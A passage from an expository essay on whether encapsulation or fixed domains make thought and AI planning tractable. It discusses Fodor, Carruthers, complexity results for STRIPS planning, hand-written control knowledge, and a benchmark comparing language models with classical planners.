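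Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, set this argument out in ten steps and conclude that it defeats itself, because Fodor's own definitions and assumptions imply that one of the premises is false. A simple planner shows that a symbol with fixed syntax can affect different plans differently. If sail(?from, ?to) has "windy" among its preconditions and drive(?from, ?to) does not, then when new input sets "windy" to false, the planner compares that symbol with the preconditions of the actions in each plan. The symbol is the same in both comparisons and each comparison is local, but the planner finds a match only in the sailing plan, so it rules out only that plan.

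The planner's task is easy because a designer has already recorded that sailing needs wind, and because a plan has only a few steps to check. A person who learns that there will be no wind may have to compare this with thousands of beliefs and intentions, most of them unrelated to wind. Ludwig and Schneider treat this as a separate difficulty, the relevance problem. So Fodor's argument from syntax does not show that a computer cannot take context into account, but it remains open whether a computer can do so in a reasonable time.

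### From tractable thought to a mind made of modules

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (*In Defense of Massive Modularity*, 2001) and some psychologists argue that modules also perform the functions Fodor assigned to the central systems. One argument for this view is that the mind is a kind of computer whose processes must be tractable, because people have limited time and energy, and that only encapsulated processes are tractable. If so, all mental processes are encapsulated, and the view's defenders conclude that the mind probably consists entirely of modules.

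Fodor argues in the opposite direction. He observes that thinking draws on information from everywhere, infers that it is not encapsulated, and concludes that nobody can yet explain it as computation. Both arguments depend on the premise that encapsulation is necessary for tractability. Carruthers supports this premise by arguing that a processor that had to access all of the agent's background beliefs would face an "unmanageable combinatorial explosion".

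"Encapsulation" can refer to several different limits, and Carruthers considers which of them would prevent the explosion. A limit on *input* restricts what a system can work on, and a limit on the *processing database* restricts what it can look up while working. A system can have either limit without the other. For example, it might accept questions on any subject but answer all of them from a database of twenty facts.

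Carruthers thinks tractability depends on the database. Restricting the input might help, but a system that accepts only questions about cups could still search its entire database to answer one. A fixed algorithm that learning cannot alter does not help much either, because it might require the system to use all of the agent's beliefs at once.

He then divides limits on the database into full and partial encapsulation. In a 2006 book he drew another distinction, between narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation. The two pairs of terms do not line up exactly:

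| Term | What the system can use besides its input | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full encapsulation | Only what its algorithm has built in, and nothing that the agent has learned | A cup detector with cup shapes written into its program |
| Partial encapsulation | A database about its own subject | A cup detector that keeps a record of each new cup it sees |
| Narrow-scope encapsulation | Nothing from outside the system | Either of the two detectors above |
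| Wide-scope encapsulation | Possibly some information from outside, but not all of it | A cup detector that can also check which rooms usually contain cups, but not the robot's calendar |

Fodor's modules have narrow-scope encapsulation. If a module needs only wide-scope encapsulation, it can bring in information from other parts of the mind, and Fodor's case against modular thought fails. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this shows only that the central systems might be modular in a different sense from Fodor's. He would have called a system that consults outside information unencapsulated.

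The wide-scope definition is also too weak to guarantee speed. A system that can consult all but one of a person's billion beliefs satisfies it, and excluding one belief in a billion will not prevent a combinatorial explosion. A defender of the argument would have to say how much information the system must be unable to consult.

Even with a suitable definition, the last step of the argument is doubtful. All modules may be encapsulated in some sense, but it doesn't follow that everything encapsulated is a module. Carruthers has not always gone as far as the argument's conclusion. In *Moderately massive modularity*, he describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

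### How modules might produce flexible thought

Anyone who thinks the mind consists of modules has to explain how people combine ideas from different subjects. Carruthers gives the example of thinking about thoughts, then horses, then a landslide, and wondering what led from one to the next. He proposes that language joins the outputs of separate modules.

Suppose someone has hidden a toy in a corner of a rectangular room. One module, which deals with shapes, produces a sentence that places the toy in a corner with a long wall on the left. Another, which deals with the properties of objects, produces "The toy is by the blue wall". The language system can merge the two by inserting "blue" into the first sentence, which then describes a corner with a long blue wall on the left. The person hears the merged sentence in inner speech. All the modules receive it as input, just as they would if someone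 else had said it, and can draw new conclusions from it.

Carruthers cites an experiment by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) on people who were disoriented in a small rectangular room. The room's shape isn't enough to identify a corner, because two diagonally opposite corners both have a long wall on the left, but the colour of a wall can settle which one it is. Rats and young children fail to combine the two clues. Adults succeed, except while they are repeating speech aloud as they hear it, which keeps their language system busy. This is good evidence that language helps people combine these two kinds of information. Carruthers says it is the only combination for which there is robust experimental evidence.

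People also have ideas that no module produced. Carruthers attributes these to a "supposer", a mechanism that makes up new sentences from similarities and past associations. A child notices that a banana is shaped roughly like a telephone, forms the sentence "The banana is a telephone", remembers that people use telephones to call grandma, and starts a pretend conversation.

A person must then decide which of these new sentences to believe. Carruthers suggests that people use the methods they had already developed for judging what others tell them. If memory is organised by content, someone assessing the statement "Buffaloes are dangerous" can look up their beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things and check for conflicts, without going through all their beliefs. Meanwhile, the modules draw conclusions from the statement that suggest further things to look up.

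Fodor argued in 2000 that a mind made only of specialised modules would need something unspecialised to send each piece of information to the right module. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett replied that nothing needs to send it if all outputs go into a shared workspace and each module responds only to those that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

This may get information about horses to the module for animals, but it doesn't determine which thoughts are worth having. Carruthers acknowledges that he has not explained what directs the modules towards the current problem, or what selects a few of their many outputs for inner speech. He hopes that attention and salience will do both, without a central executive. So the relevance problem has moved to the mechanism that selects the next sentence. He also admits that intuitions about which processes are tractable are notoriously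 unreliable, and that he is relying on future work in artificial intelligence to confirm his own.

Carruthers faces a different difficulty with the search for beliefs about buffaloes. He says this search is fast because memory is organised by content. But a memory organised this way can supply a belief on any subject, so the search's speed does not come from restricting which beliefs can be consulted.

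### A small database and a hard problem

Encapsulation can reduce the computation needed to access stored information. But Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, argues that perception faces much deeper computational challenges, which could make the computation spent on access irrelevant. He finds no compelling reason to believe that encapsulation even helps explain how perception can be fast.

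Perception has to recover a detailed description of the world from poor input, often within milliseconds. This could be hard even for a system with no access to beliefs. Suppose an image has 100 grey patches, and each could be either a pale surface in shadow or a dark surface in bright light. The image then has 2¹⁰⁰ possible interpretations, as many as the describable states of a planning problem with 100 fluents. Encapsulation stops the visual system from consulting the viewer's beliefs about birthdays, but it rules out none of these interpretations. The visual system must have some way to avoid considering most of them, and that would explain its speed far better than encapsulation does.

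A household errand shows the same thing. A robot starts in the study and has to visit 20 other rooms by the shortest route. Its database contains only the 210 distances between pairs of rooms. The robot could visit the rooms in 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion orders each second would need 77 years to check them all.

The computer could finish in about a second with a better method. For each set of rooms, and each room in which a visit to that set could end, it finds the shortest route and stores it. It builds the answers for larger sets from those for smaller ones, so it never works out the same part of a route twice. This takes about 100 million steps. The robot has the same 210 numbers as before, so all of the improvement comes from how the computer uses them. The work still roughly doubles with each additional room, and no known method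 guarantees the shortest route in polynomial time.

Additional information can even make a search easier. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* proves that visual search, the task of finding a target in a display, is NP-complete if a system works only from the image, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time. The whole difficulty comes from having to determine which pixels belong to objects. With guidance from the task, the time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the display.

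Fodor could answer that the guidance is part of the module's input, so the module can receive it and remain encapsulated. This may be right, but then the module is fast because of the guidance. An equally encapsulated module without the guidance would have to solve the harder problem, so encapsulation is not sufficient for speed.

### A large database and an easy search

Encapsulation might still be necessary for fast thinking. Examining every one of a billion facts would be slow, and people have enough beliefs to make this a serious worry. But a process can have access to a billion facts without examining them all.

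Suppose the robot has stored a billion facts in alphabetical order and needs to find the one that begins "cup, location". It looks at the fact in the middle of the list. If "cup, location" comes earlier in the alphabet, the robot rules out the second half, and otherwise it rules out the first half. It then does the same with the remaining half. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, about 30 comparisons are enough to find any fact, and another billion facts would add one comparison.

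A web search engine relies on a similar idea. Before a query arrives, the engine builds an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs. When someone types a query, it looks up the lists for those words instead of reading the whole web. Building the index takes a lot of work, but the engine can reuse it for millions of queries.

The philosopher Richard Samuels (2005) raised the corresponding objection to the argument for massive modularity in *The complexity of cognition*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, tractability requires only that a process not *use* all of the available information, whereas the argument assumes the stronger condition that some of the information must be *unavailable*. The robot in the example uses at most about 30 facts in one search, but it can consult any fact.

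Samuels had already described an alternative to massive modularity, the "Library Model of Cognition", in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative of this kind, in which a small number of general problem-solvers can draw on a library of specialised programs. Someone can consult a cookery book in a large library without reading the law reports, even if the law section is open to them.

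Carruthers later gave up the requirement that modules be encapsulated, and in *Massively Modular Models of Mind* he argues for a weaker notion of a module. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) he accepts that research on simple rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers generally understand that view.

Speech perception may be a natural example of a process that is fast without being fully encapsulated. In one experiment, researchers replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel" with a noise. People who heard that the "-eel" was on the axle filled in the gap to make "wheel", and people who heard that it was on the orange made "peel". They could not have chosen between the two words using only a list of English words, because both are on it. They seem to have used their understanding of the rest of the sentence.

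The evidence about vision is more doubtful. Some experiments appear to show that beliefs and desires change what people see, but Firestone and Scholl (2016) argue that many of the results reflect judgement, memory or attention instead. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one did. When the experimenters in a follow-up told people to report only how far away the target looked, the difference disappeared. So vision may well be largely encapsulated, as the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests. But the illusion shows only that a belief doesn't change what people see, not whether this saves any time.

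### Finding a fact and recognising that it matters

An index retrieves facts that match a query, but those facts may not be relevant. Suppose the robot searches its memory for "cup" and "kitchen" before fetching the cup. It finds the price of the cup, the colour of the kitchen walls and several hundred other facts that make no difference. The record that somebody mops on Fridays contains neither word, so the search misses it, and the robot can't use it to predict the wet floor in the earlier example.

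The robot could continue from "kitchen" to "floor", from "floor" to "wet" and so on until it reached the mopping. But each word also leads to many others. If each fact leads to 20 more, four steps produce 160,000 facts. The index can return each one almost instantly, but the robot still has to judge which are relevant to its errand.

Fodor qualifies his remark about botany and astronomy with "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". Dietrich and Fields make the same difficulty explicit, noting that people can rarely tell in advance which information is relevant to a hypothesis and often recognise the connection only afterwards. For example, someone who already knew that mopping mattered to fetching a cup could simply have searched for "mopping".

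This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a search engine solves the relevance problem, but it does not show that tractable processes must be encapsulated. An encapsulated planner with no access to the mopping schedule won't find it either. It plans quickly because it never looks for such facts, and the robot still slips. A robot with an index could also stop searching after a second and act on what it had found. It would sometimes miss something important, as people do, but no fact would be permanently out of its reach.

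Encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast thinking. Brooke-Wilson reaches the same conclusion about the tractability of perception. Whether encapsulation helps depends on what a process does with the information it can reach. A process that only looks facts up in an index gains little, because the number of comparisons rises only from 20 to 30 as the store grows from a million facts to a billion. Dennett's robot R1D1, which tried to deduce everything that followed from its action, would have gained much more from a smaller store. So would a planner that grounds its actions before it searches, because leaving out an object removes every grounded action that contains it.

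## Does a predefined domain make planning tractable?

A predefined domain fixes the predicates and actions a planner can use. This sometimes makes planning fast. For example, a planner for stacking blocks can handle hundreds of them using a two-line rule. But researchers have also written a single fixed domain in which planning is as hard as STRIPS planning in general, and have shown that a modest amount of extra advice is unlikely to make planning easy for every set of actions.

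### Why planning is hard in general

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The input is a list of fluents, a list of grounded actions, a starting state and a goal.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists usually assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than anything in NP.

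Bylander showed that planning belongs to PSPACE by showing that a little memory is enough. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ states. A plan that visits a state twice contains a loop, which we can cut out, so if there is any plan, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That plan may still be too long to store, but the computer doesn't have to store it. To find out whether N steps are enough to get from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point, checking whether N/2 steps are enough to get there and N/2 more are enough to finish. It checks each half in the same way, halving the number of steps until only one is left. In the cup problem, the right halfway point is the state in which the robot is in the kitchen holding the cup, with two steps before it and two after.

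The computer can erase its work on one halfway point before it tries the next. With 100 fluents, it has to store a chain of about 100 unfinished questions, each with three 100-bit states, which takes about 4 kilobytes. However, it may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ halfway points for a single question.

Bylander also had to show that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, and did this by writing a computer as a set of actions. The computer is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model with a tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square, replaces it, moves to a neighbouring square and changes its internal state. Suppose it is at square 5 in state q and reads x, and its program tells it to write y, move right and go into state r. Three actions reproduce this step:

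| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| begin | at(5, q), in(5, x) | do(5, q, x) | at(5, q) |
| write | do(5, q, x), in(5, x) | in(5, y) | in(5, x) |
| move on | do(5, q, x), in(5, y) | at(6, r) | do(5, q, x) |

Here, in(5, x) means square 5 contains x, at(5, q) means the machine is at square 5 in state q, and do(5, q, x) means it is partway through the step. One more kind of action makes the goal true when the machine accepts its input. A plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a fast planner would let us quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

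Each action in this proof has only two preconditions and two effects, while picking up a cup has three of each. Edelkamp and colleagues report that planning remains PSPACE-complete when each action has two preconditions and only one effect, contrary to Bylander's conjecture. In early 2026 they still listed the case of one precondition and one effect as open.

These results concern the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, they imply that no method is fast on every planning problem, but a method may still be fast on most of the problems people care about.

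### Making the actions simpler

Bylander looked for restrictions on actions that would make planning easier. Several of them work, but they would ruin even the household domain:

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists | Effect on the household domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | PSPACE-complete | None |
| No delete lists | NP-complete | A robot that moves to the kitchen is also still in the study |
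| No delete lists, and no action requires a fact to be false | Polynomial | The same |
| One effect per action, and no action requires a fact to be false | Polynomial | Picking up the cup cannot both put it in the hand and remove it from the room |
| One precondition per action, and a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial | Picking up the cup cannot require both the robot and the cup to be in the room |
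| No preconditions | Polynomial | The robot can pick up the cup from another room |

Removing delete lists helps because facts then only accumulate. Every useful action makes at least one more fact true, so with 100 fluents a plan never needs more than 100 steps, and a proposed plan can be checked quickly. Finding a plan can still be difficult, because making a fact true may permanently block an action that requires it to be false. If no action has such a requirement, no action can block another, so the planner can apply every applicable action until nothing new becomes true and then check whether the goal has been reached.

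Many planners use this easier version, which ignores the delete lists, to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They then search for a real plan with the full descriptions.

Bylander concluded that an interesting domain needs actions with several preconditions and both positive and negative effects, so restricting a general planner enough to guarantee polynomial time would destroy its generality. He speculated that research would move towards many special-purpose planning problems, each with its own techniques.

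### One domain that holds every problem

In Bylander's proof, each Turing machine needs its own set of actions, so a designer who has fixed the domain might hope the proof does not apply.

Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that planning is EXPSPACE-complete when the action descriptions contain variables and are supplied with each problem. This means that it can require an exponential amount of memory. If the designer fixes the descriptions in advance, planning is in PSPACE, so it needs only a polynomial amount. The improvement comes from the limit on the number of parameters. For example, an action with three parameters has at most m³ grounded forms when there are m objects. But for some fixed sets of actions, planning is still PSPACE-complete.

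The difficulty disappears in theory if the designer also fixes the objects, because the number of possible problems is then finite and a table could contain the answer to each. With 100 fluents, however, the table would need entries for 2¹⁰⁰ starting states.

Haslum and Corrêa constructed an extreme example of a fixed domain. It has two types of object, "action" and "proposition", and only one action of its own, called apply. In outline, it works like this:

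```
apply(a)
  precondition:  true(p) for every p such that pre(a, p)
  effects:       true(p) for every p such that add(a, p)
                 not true(p) for every p such that del(a, p),
                     unless add(a, p)
```

Cups and rooms appear in the problem file, not in the domain. The household problem's eight grounded actions and six fluents become 14 objects, with names such as pick-up-cup-kitchen and hand-empty. The starting state contains 34 facts that describe the actions, such as pre(pick-up-cup-kitchen, hand-empty), and three that describe what is true at the start.

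Suppose the robot has reached the kitchen and the planner considers apply(pick-up-cup-kitchen). It checks the three propositions that this object requires and finds them all true. Applying the action makes holding-cup true and makes hand-empty and at-cup-kitchen false, just as the original pick-up action did. The whole plan is four uses of apply, with the four familiar steps as arguments.

Any other grounded planning problem fits into the domain in the same way, including those that encode Turing machines. A special-purpose planner for this domain would therefore have to be a general planner. Haslum and Corrêa conclude that domain-specific planning is "futile" in the general case if domains are defined as they are in PDDL.

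The construction requires grounding the problem before writing it as an instance of the universal domain, which can make the instance very large. In the freight example from the first section, the action of loading a container has 45 million grounded forms, so that action alone would add 45 million objects. In the worst case, the instance grows exponentially with the size of the original files.

Haslum and Corrêa prove that no better-designed PDDL domain could avoid this. In any fixed domain, the predicates have at most some number k of parameters. With m objects there are at most about mᵏ facts, so a shortest plan has at most about 2^(mᵏ) steps. But some domain and problem files with a size proportional to n log n have a shortest plan of 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) steps. To represent such a problem, the universal domain would need at least 2^((n−1)/k) objects, which is about a million when n is 41 and k is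 2.

The universal domain shows that fixing a domain doesn't by itself make planning easier. It restricts almost nothing, because each problem file supplies its own actions. No designer would write this domain for a household robot, and its existence doesn't show that fetching cups is hard.

### Advice that works for every starting state and goal

If the designer fixes the fluents and the grounded actions, only the starting state and the goal can vary. An expert could then spend years studying the actions and attach advice for the planner, such as rules, shortcuts or stored plans. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, asked whether such advice can always make planning easy. They call a set of fluents and actions a "frame", a term unrelated to the frame problem.

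Their Theorem 38 is as follows. Let p be any polynomial, and suppose that both of these conditions hold:

- A function g assigns to every set f of fluents and actions a string of bits, g(f), whose length is at most proportional to p(size of f).
- An algorithm receives g(f) together with any planning problem that consists of f, a starting state and a goal, and correctly answers whether the problem has a plan.

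If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly general classes of problems that begins with P and NP. A typical problem in NP is to decide whether something exists, such as a timetable without clashes. Problems at higher levels alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as deciding whether there is a move that works against every reply. A collapse would mean that beyond some level, adding more alternations does not produce harder problems. Most computer scientists think this very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

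The theorem limits only the length of the advice. Without that limit, the advice could be a table of all the answers. The expert may find the advice by any method, and g does not even have to be computable.

The proof uses the problem of showing that a list of conditions is impossible to satisfy. Suppose Ann and Bob may each come to dinner or stay away, and the host has three conditions: at least one of them comes, Ann stays away, and Bob stays away. If neither comes, the first condition is broken. If Ann comes, the second is broken, and if only Bob comes, the third is broken. Every combination breaks some condition, so the list is impossible to satisfy.

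Bäckström and Jonsson turn this check into a plan. Some of the fluents form a counter that runs through all the combinations, and the counter can advance only after another action identifies a condition that the current combination breaks. The plan can therefore reach its goal only if every combination breaks a condition. If the host dropped the condition about Bob, the counter would get stuck at the combination in which only Bob comes to dinner.

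For n guests, the set has one fluent for every condition that someone could impose (in the actual proof, each condition mentions three guests), and the starting state makes the fluents for the chosen conditions true. Every list of conditions on n guests therefore uses the same fluents and actions, and must also use the same advice. With 100 guests there are more than a million possible conditions, and so more than 2^1,000,000 possible lists. The advice is too short to contain an answer for each list.

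If the advice made planning fast, one short string for each n would be enough to recognise all impossible lists for n guests in polynomial time. This problem is coNP-complete, and earlier theorems show that such strings could exist for it only if the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Bäckström and Jonsson use the theorem to explain why several popular techniques help with some problems and fail with others. These include storing useful sequences of actions, called macros, and planning the most important steps first, then filling in the details. One automatic method that fills in details later succeeded on many examples but sometimes produced exponentially long plans where short ones existed. The theorem doesn't directly apply to landmarks, which are subgoals that every plan must achieve, because a planner works them out again for each starting state and goal.

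It applies only to methods that must work for every set of fluents and actions, so people can still write excellent advice for a particular family of problems.

### Rules for stacking blocks

In the *blocks world*, a standard test domain, blocks stand on a table or on each other. A planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Bylander's encoding has b³ − b² grounded actions for b blocks, which is 900 for ten blocks and 990,000 for a hundred. Yet finding a plan is easy. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* gives the obvious method of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice.

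A general planner doesn't start with this method, but a person can supply it. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) describes TLPlan, a planner that accepts it as rules written in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. TLPlan searches forwards from the starting state, and when a partial plan breaks a rule, it abandons that plan and every extension of it.

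Call a block *settled* if neither it nor any block underneath it has to move again to reach the goal. A suitable rule for the blocks world is:

```
always, for every block x:
    if x is settled now, it is settled in the next state; and
    if the next state puts x on a block it is not on now,
        x is settled in the next state
```

In other words, never disturb a settled block, and never put a block on top of another unless it can stay there.

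Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The rule leaves only one move in each state:

| State | Possible moves | Moves the rule allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C on A, B on the table | C to the table, C onto B, B onto C | C to the table |
| All three on the table | Any block onto either of the others (six moves) | B onto C |
| B on C, A on the table | A onto B, B onto A, B to the table | A onto B |

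At the start, no block is settled. Putting C onto B breaks the rule because B still has to move, and putting B onto C breaks it because A, at the bottom of that stack, still has to move. Once C is on the table it is settled, and B can go on top of it. In larger problems the rule may allow several moves, but none of them leads to a dead end, so the planner never has to backtrack.

Task decomposition is another way to supply this knowledge. The domain's author writes *methods*, which are recipes for splitting a task into smaller tasks. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) explains that the planner chooses a method that applies, splits the task, and does the same with the resulting tasks until only actions are left. If the pieces don't fit together, it goes back and tries other methods. SHOP2 is a well-known planner of this kind. According to *SHOP2* (2011), it works out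 the steps in the order the agent will carry them out, so it always has the current state to consult.

For the task of arranging the blocks, three methods are enough:

- If some block can go directly to a place where it will be settled, move it there and repeat the task.
- Otherwise, if some unsettled block is on another block and has nothing on top of it, move it to the table and repeat the task.
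- Otherwise, stop.

In the example, the first method moves C to the table, where it is settled. It then moves B onto C and A onto B, the same three moves as before.

The two approaches behave differently if the author forgets a method or a rule. Son, Baral and colleagues point out in *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning* that planners such as SHOP2 cannot plan without their hand-written methods. If the author leaves out the first method, the planner in the example puts C on the table and stops without building the stack. TLPlan treats every action as permitted until a rule excludes it, so a missing rule slows the search, but the planner can still find the plan.

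### How hand-written rules did in competition

In 2002 an international planning competition tested this approach on a large scale. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report the results for fourteen planners on problems that included deliveries, satellite observations and planetary rovers. Three of the planners used hand-written knowledge. These are their results and those of three leading planners without it:

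| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHOP2 | Yes | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Yes | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Yes | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | No | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | No | 508 | 331 |
| FF | No | 284 | 237 |

The planners with hand-written knowledge attempted more problems partly because the organisers set additional, larger ones for them. FF, a general planner, also tried 76 of these larger problems and solved 70.

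On the problems that both groups attempted, the best planners with hand-written knowledge were consistently faster than the best general planners, but their plans were not consistently better. In one set of problems in which actions took time, LPG, a general planner, produced better plans than TLPlan, which used hand-written knowledge.

The largest difference in quality came from some satellite problems in which the stated goals were almost trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a target, but the score depended on how much data the satellites collected. FF found short plans that achieved the goals but collected no data. SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more than the general planners because experts could write rules for them that took the score into account.

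Long and Fox had hoped to measure how much effort it took to write the rules, but found no useful way to do so. The teams had about two months to study the domains and test their rules, and one competitor remarked that the results would have been significantly worse with less time. It is also impossible to separate the quality of a planner from the quality of the rules its team wrote. Still, the competition shows that experts can write effective rules for several quite different domains in about two months, which a pessimistic reader of Theorem 38 might have doubted.

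### Any plan or the shortest plan

Even in the blocks world, planning is easy only if any plan will do. Bylander reports earlier proofs that finding a shortest plan there is NP-hard. Several blocks may be in each other's way, so the planner must choose which to put aside on the table. A good choice can free several other blocks at once, and the planner may have to compare many combinations of choices to find the best. The same contrast can arise with much simpler actions. Suppose a shop sells ingredients in mixed boxes of three, and a cook needs one of everything. Buying every box is an obvious valid plan. But Bylander proved that minimizing the number of actions is NP-complete for problems of this form, in which each action has no preconditions and adds at most three facts.

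In other domains, the plan can be too long to write out. Erol and colleagues mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The length of the shortest solution is easy to calculate (2⁶⁴ − 1 moves for 64 discs), but a computer that printed a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to print it. So whether a domain is tractable depends on whether the user wants to know if a plan exists, to have any plan, or to have the shortest one.

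### Language models against planners

For several years, studies found that large language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that this is no longer true. The May 2026 version compared language models with three leading planners on eight domains from the 2023 planning competition.

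The test used 45 newly generated problems for each domain, 360 in total, so that the models could not have seen the solutions during training. The largest blocks-world problems had 477 blocks. Each model received the domain and problem files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked whether its plan was valid. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

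The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all action, predicate and object names. This doesn't affect an ordinary planner, which treats "truck" as just a symbol, but it prevents a language model from using anything it has learned about trucks.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with obscured names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
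| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved more problems than any of the planners when the names were meaningful, and nearly as many as the best planner when the names were obscured. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the small differences may be partly due to chance. In the Transport domain, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 problems with ordinary names and 34 with obscured ones. But the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is much too large to be due to chance.

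Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the obscured names, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the blocks world and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. What it had learned about these domains in training may have helped. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the ordinary names, so its success doesn't depend on remembering the domains.

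The results varied greatly between domains. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. In Miconic, which involves lifts, all three planners solved all 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do particularly well where plans repeat a pattern of actions. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put everything on the table and rebuilt the stacks, so it came up with the kind of knowledge that an expert writes by hand for TLPlan.

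This is consistent with Bylander's theorem, which allows a method to succeed on any number of particular problems. The models also use far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues report that ordinary planners still have a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans, which this test didn't require.

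### The shape of a domain

The blocks world and the universal domain are both fixed, but only the blocks world has an easy method that always finds a plan. The difference is in their structure, meaning how the facts in each domain depend on each other. In the blocks world, a planner can always undo an arrangement by moving blocks to the table, and it can build each stack without disturbing the finished parts. The universal domain has no such guarantees, because its problem files can contain any actions.

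Brafman and Domshlak (2011), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, made this idea precise for domains in which each action changes only one variable. Planning remains PSPACE-complete under this restriction alone, so they looked at the domain's *causal graph*, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the second can depend on the value of the first.

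They illustrate this with the valves of a spacecraft engine. Two switches determine whether a valve's driver can open or close. The driver and a safety unit determine whether the valve itself can change, and one safety unit may serve several valves. The graph has arrows from the switches to the driver, from the driver to the valve, and from the safety unit to each valve it serves. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, only one route connects any two points.

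Brafman and Domshlak give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a plan, or establishes that none exists, for graphs of this shape with a fixed limit on how many arrows lead into each point. It works out the most times each variable could usefully change, then uses these limits to build the plan without backtracking. The problem is NP-complete under a slightly looser condition, that at most one route between any two points follows the direction of the arrows.

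Engineers could use such results when they design the hardware. If they changed the spacecraft so that the safety unit also had to approve every change to a driver, there would be two routes from the safety unit to each valve, one direct and one through the driver. The polynomial-time guarantee would then no longer apply, even though the new domain would be as fixed as the old one.

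## Can a program work out which facts a task does not need?

Even in a well-structured domain, a single task needs only part of the description, and the rest slows the planner down. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020), Silver, Chitnis and colleagues added unnecessary objects to small problems from several standard domains. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, took substantially longer as the number of extra objects grew.

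Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler (1997) pointed out in *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* that Graphplan, then the most efficient planning system, worked forwards from the starting state and did not filter out most kinds of irrelevant information.

No program can quickly find everything that is safe to delete. Suppose an action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal is added to any planning problem. The enlarged problem has a plan, but deleting the new action leaves a solvable problem only if the original problem had a plan. So a program that could always decide whether an action was safe to delete could also decide whether any planning problem has a plan, and that decision problem is PSPACE-complete.

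A fast program must therefore either delete only what it can prove unnecessary, which leaves some useless material in place, or guess, and sometimes delete something the task needs. Provably safe methods can still remove a lot. *Safe, Strong, and Tractable Relevance Analysis for Planning* (Haslum, Helmert and Jonsson, 2013) starts from a method that always preserves an optimal plan if one exists, but takes exponential time, and presents a polynomial-time version that prunes almost as much.

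### Working back from the goal

*Task Scoping* describes a provable method and illustrates it with a playroom, where an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker around a grid. The room contains a thermostat, a light switch, a green button, a red button, a ball, a bell and a monkey. When the lights are on, the green button starts the music and the red button stops it. When the music is on, the agent can put its eye and hand on the ball and its marker on the bell, then throw the ball at the bell, which frightens the monkey. The thermostat affects only the temperature.

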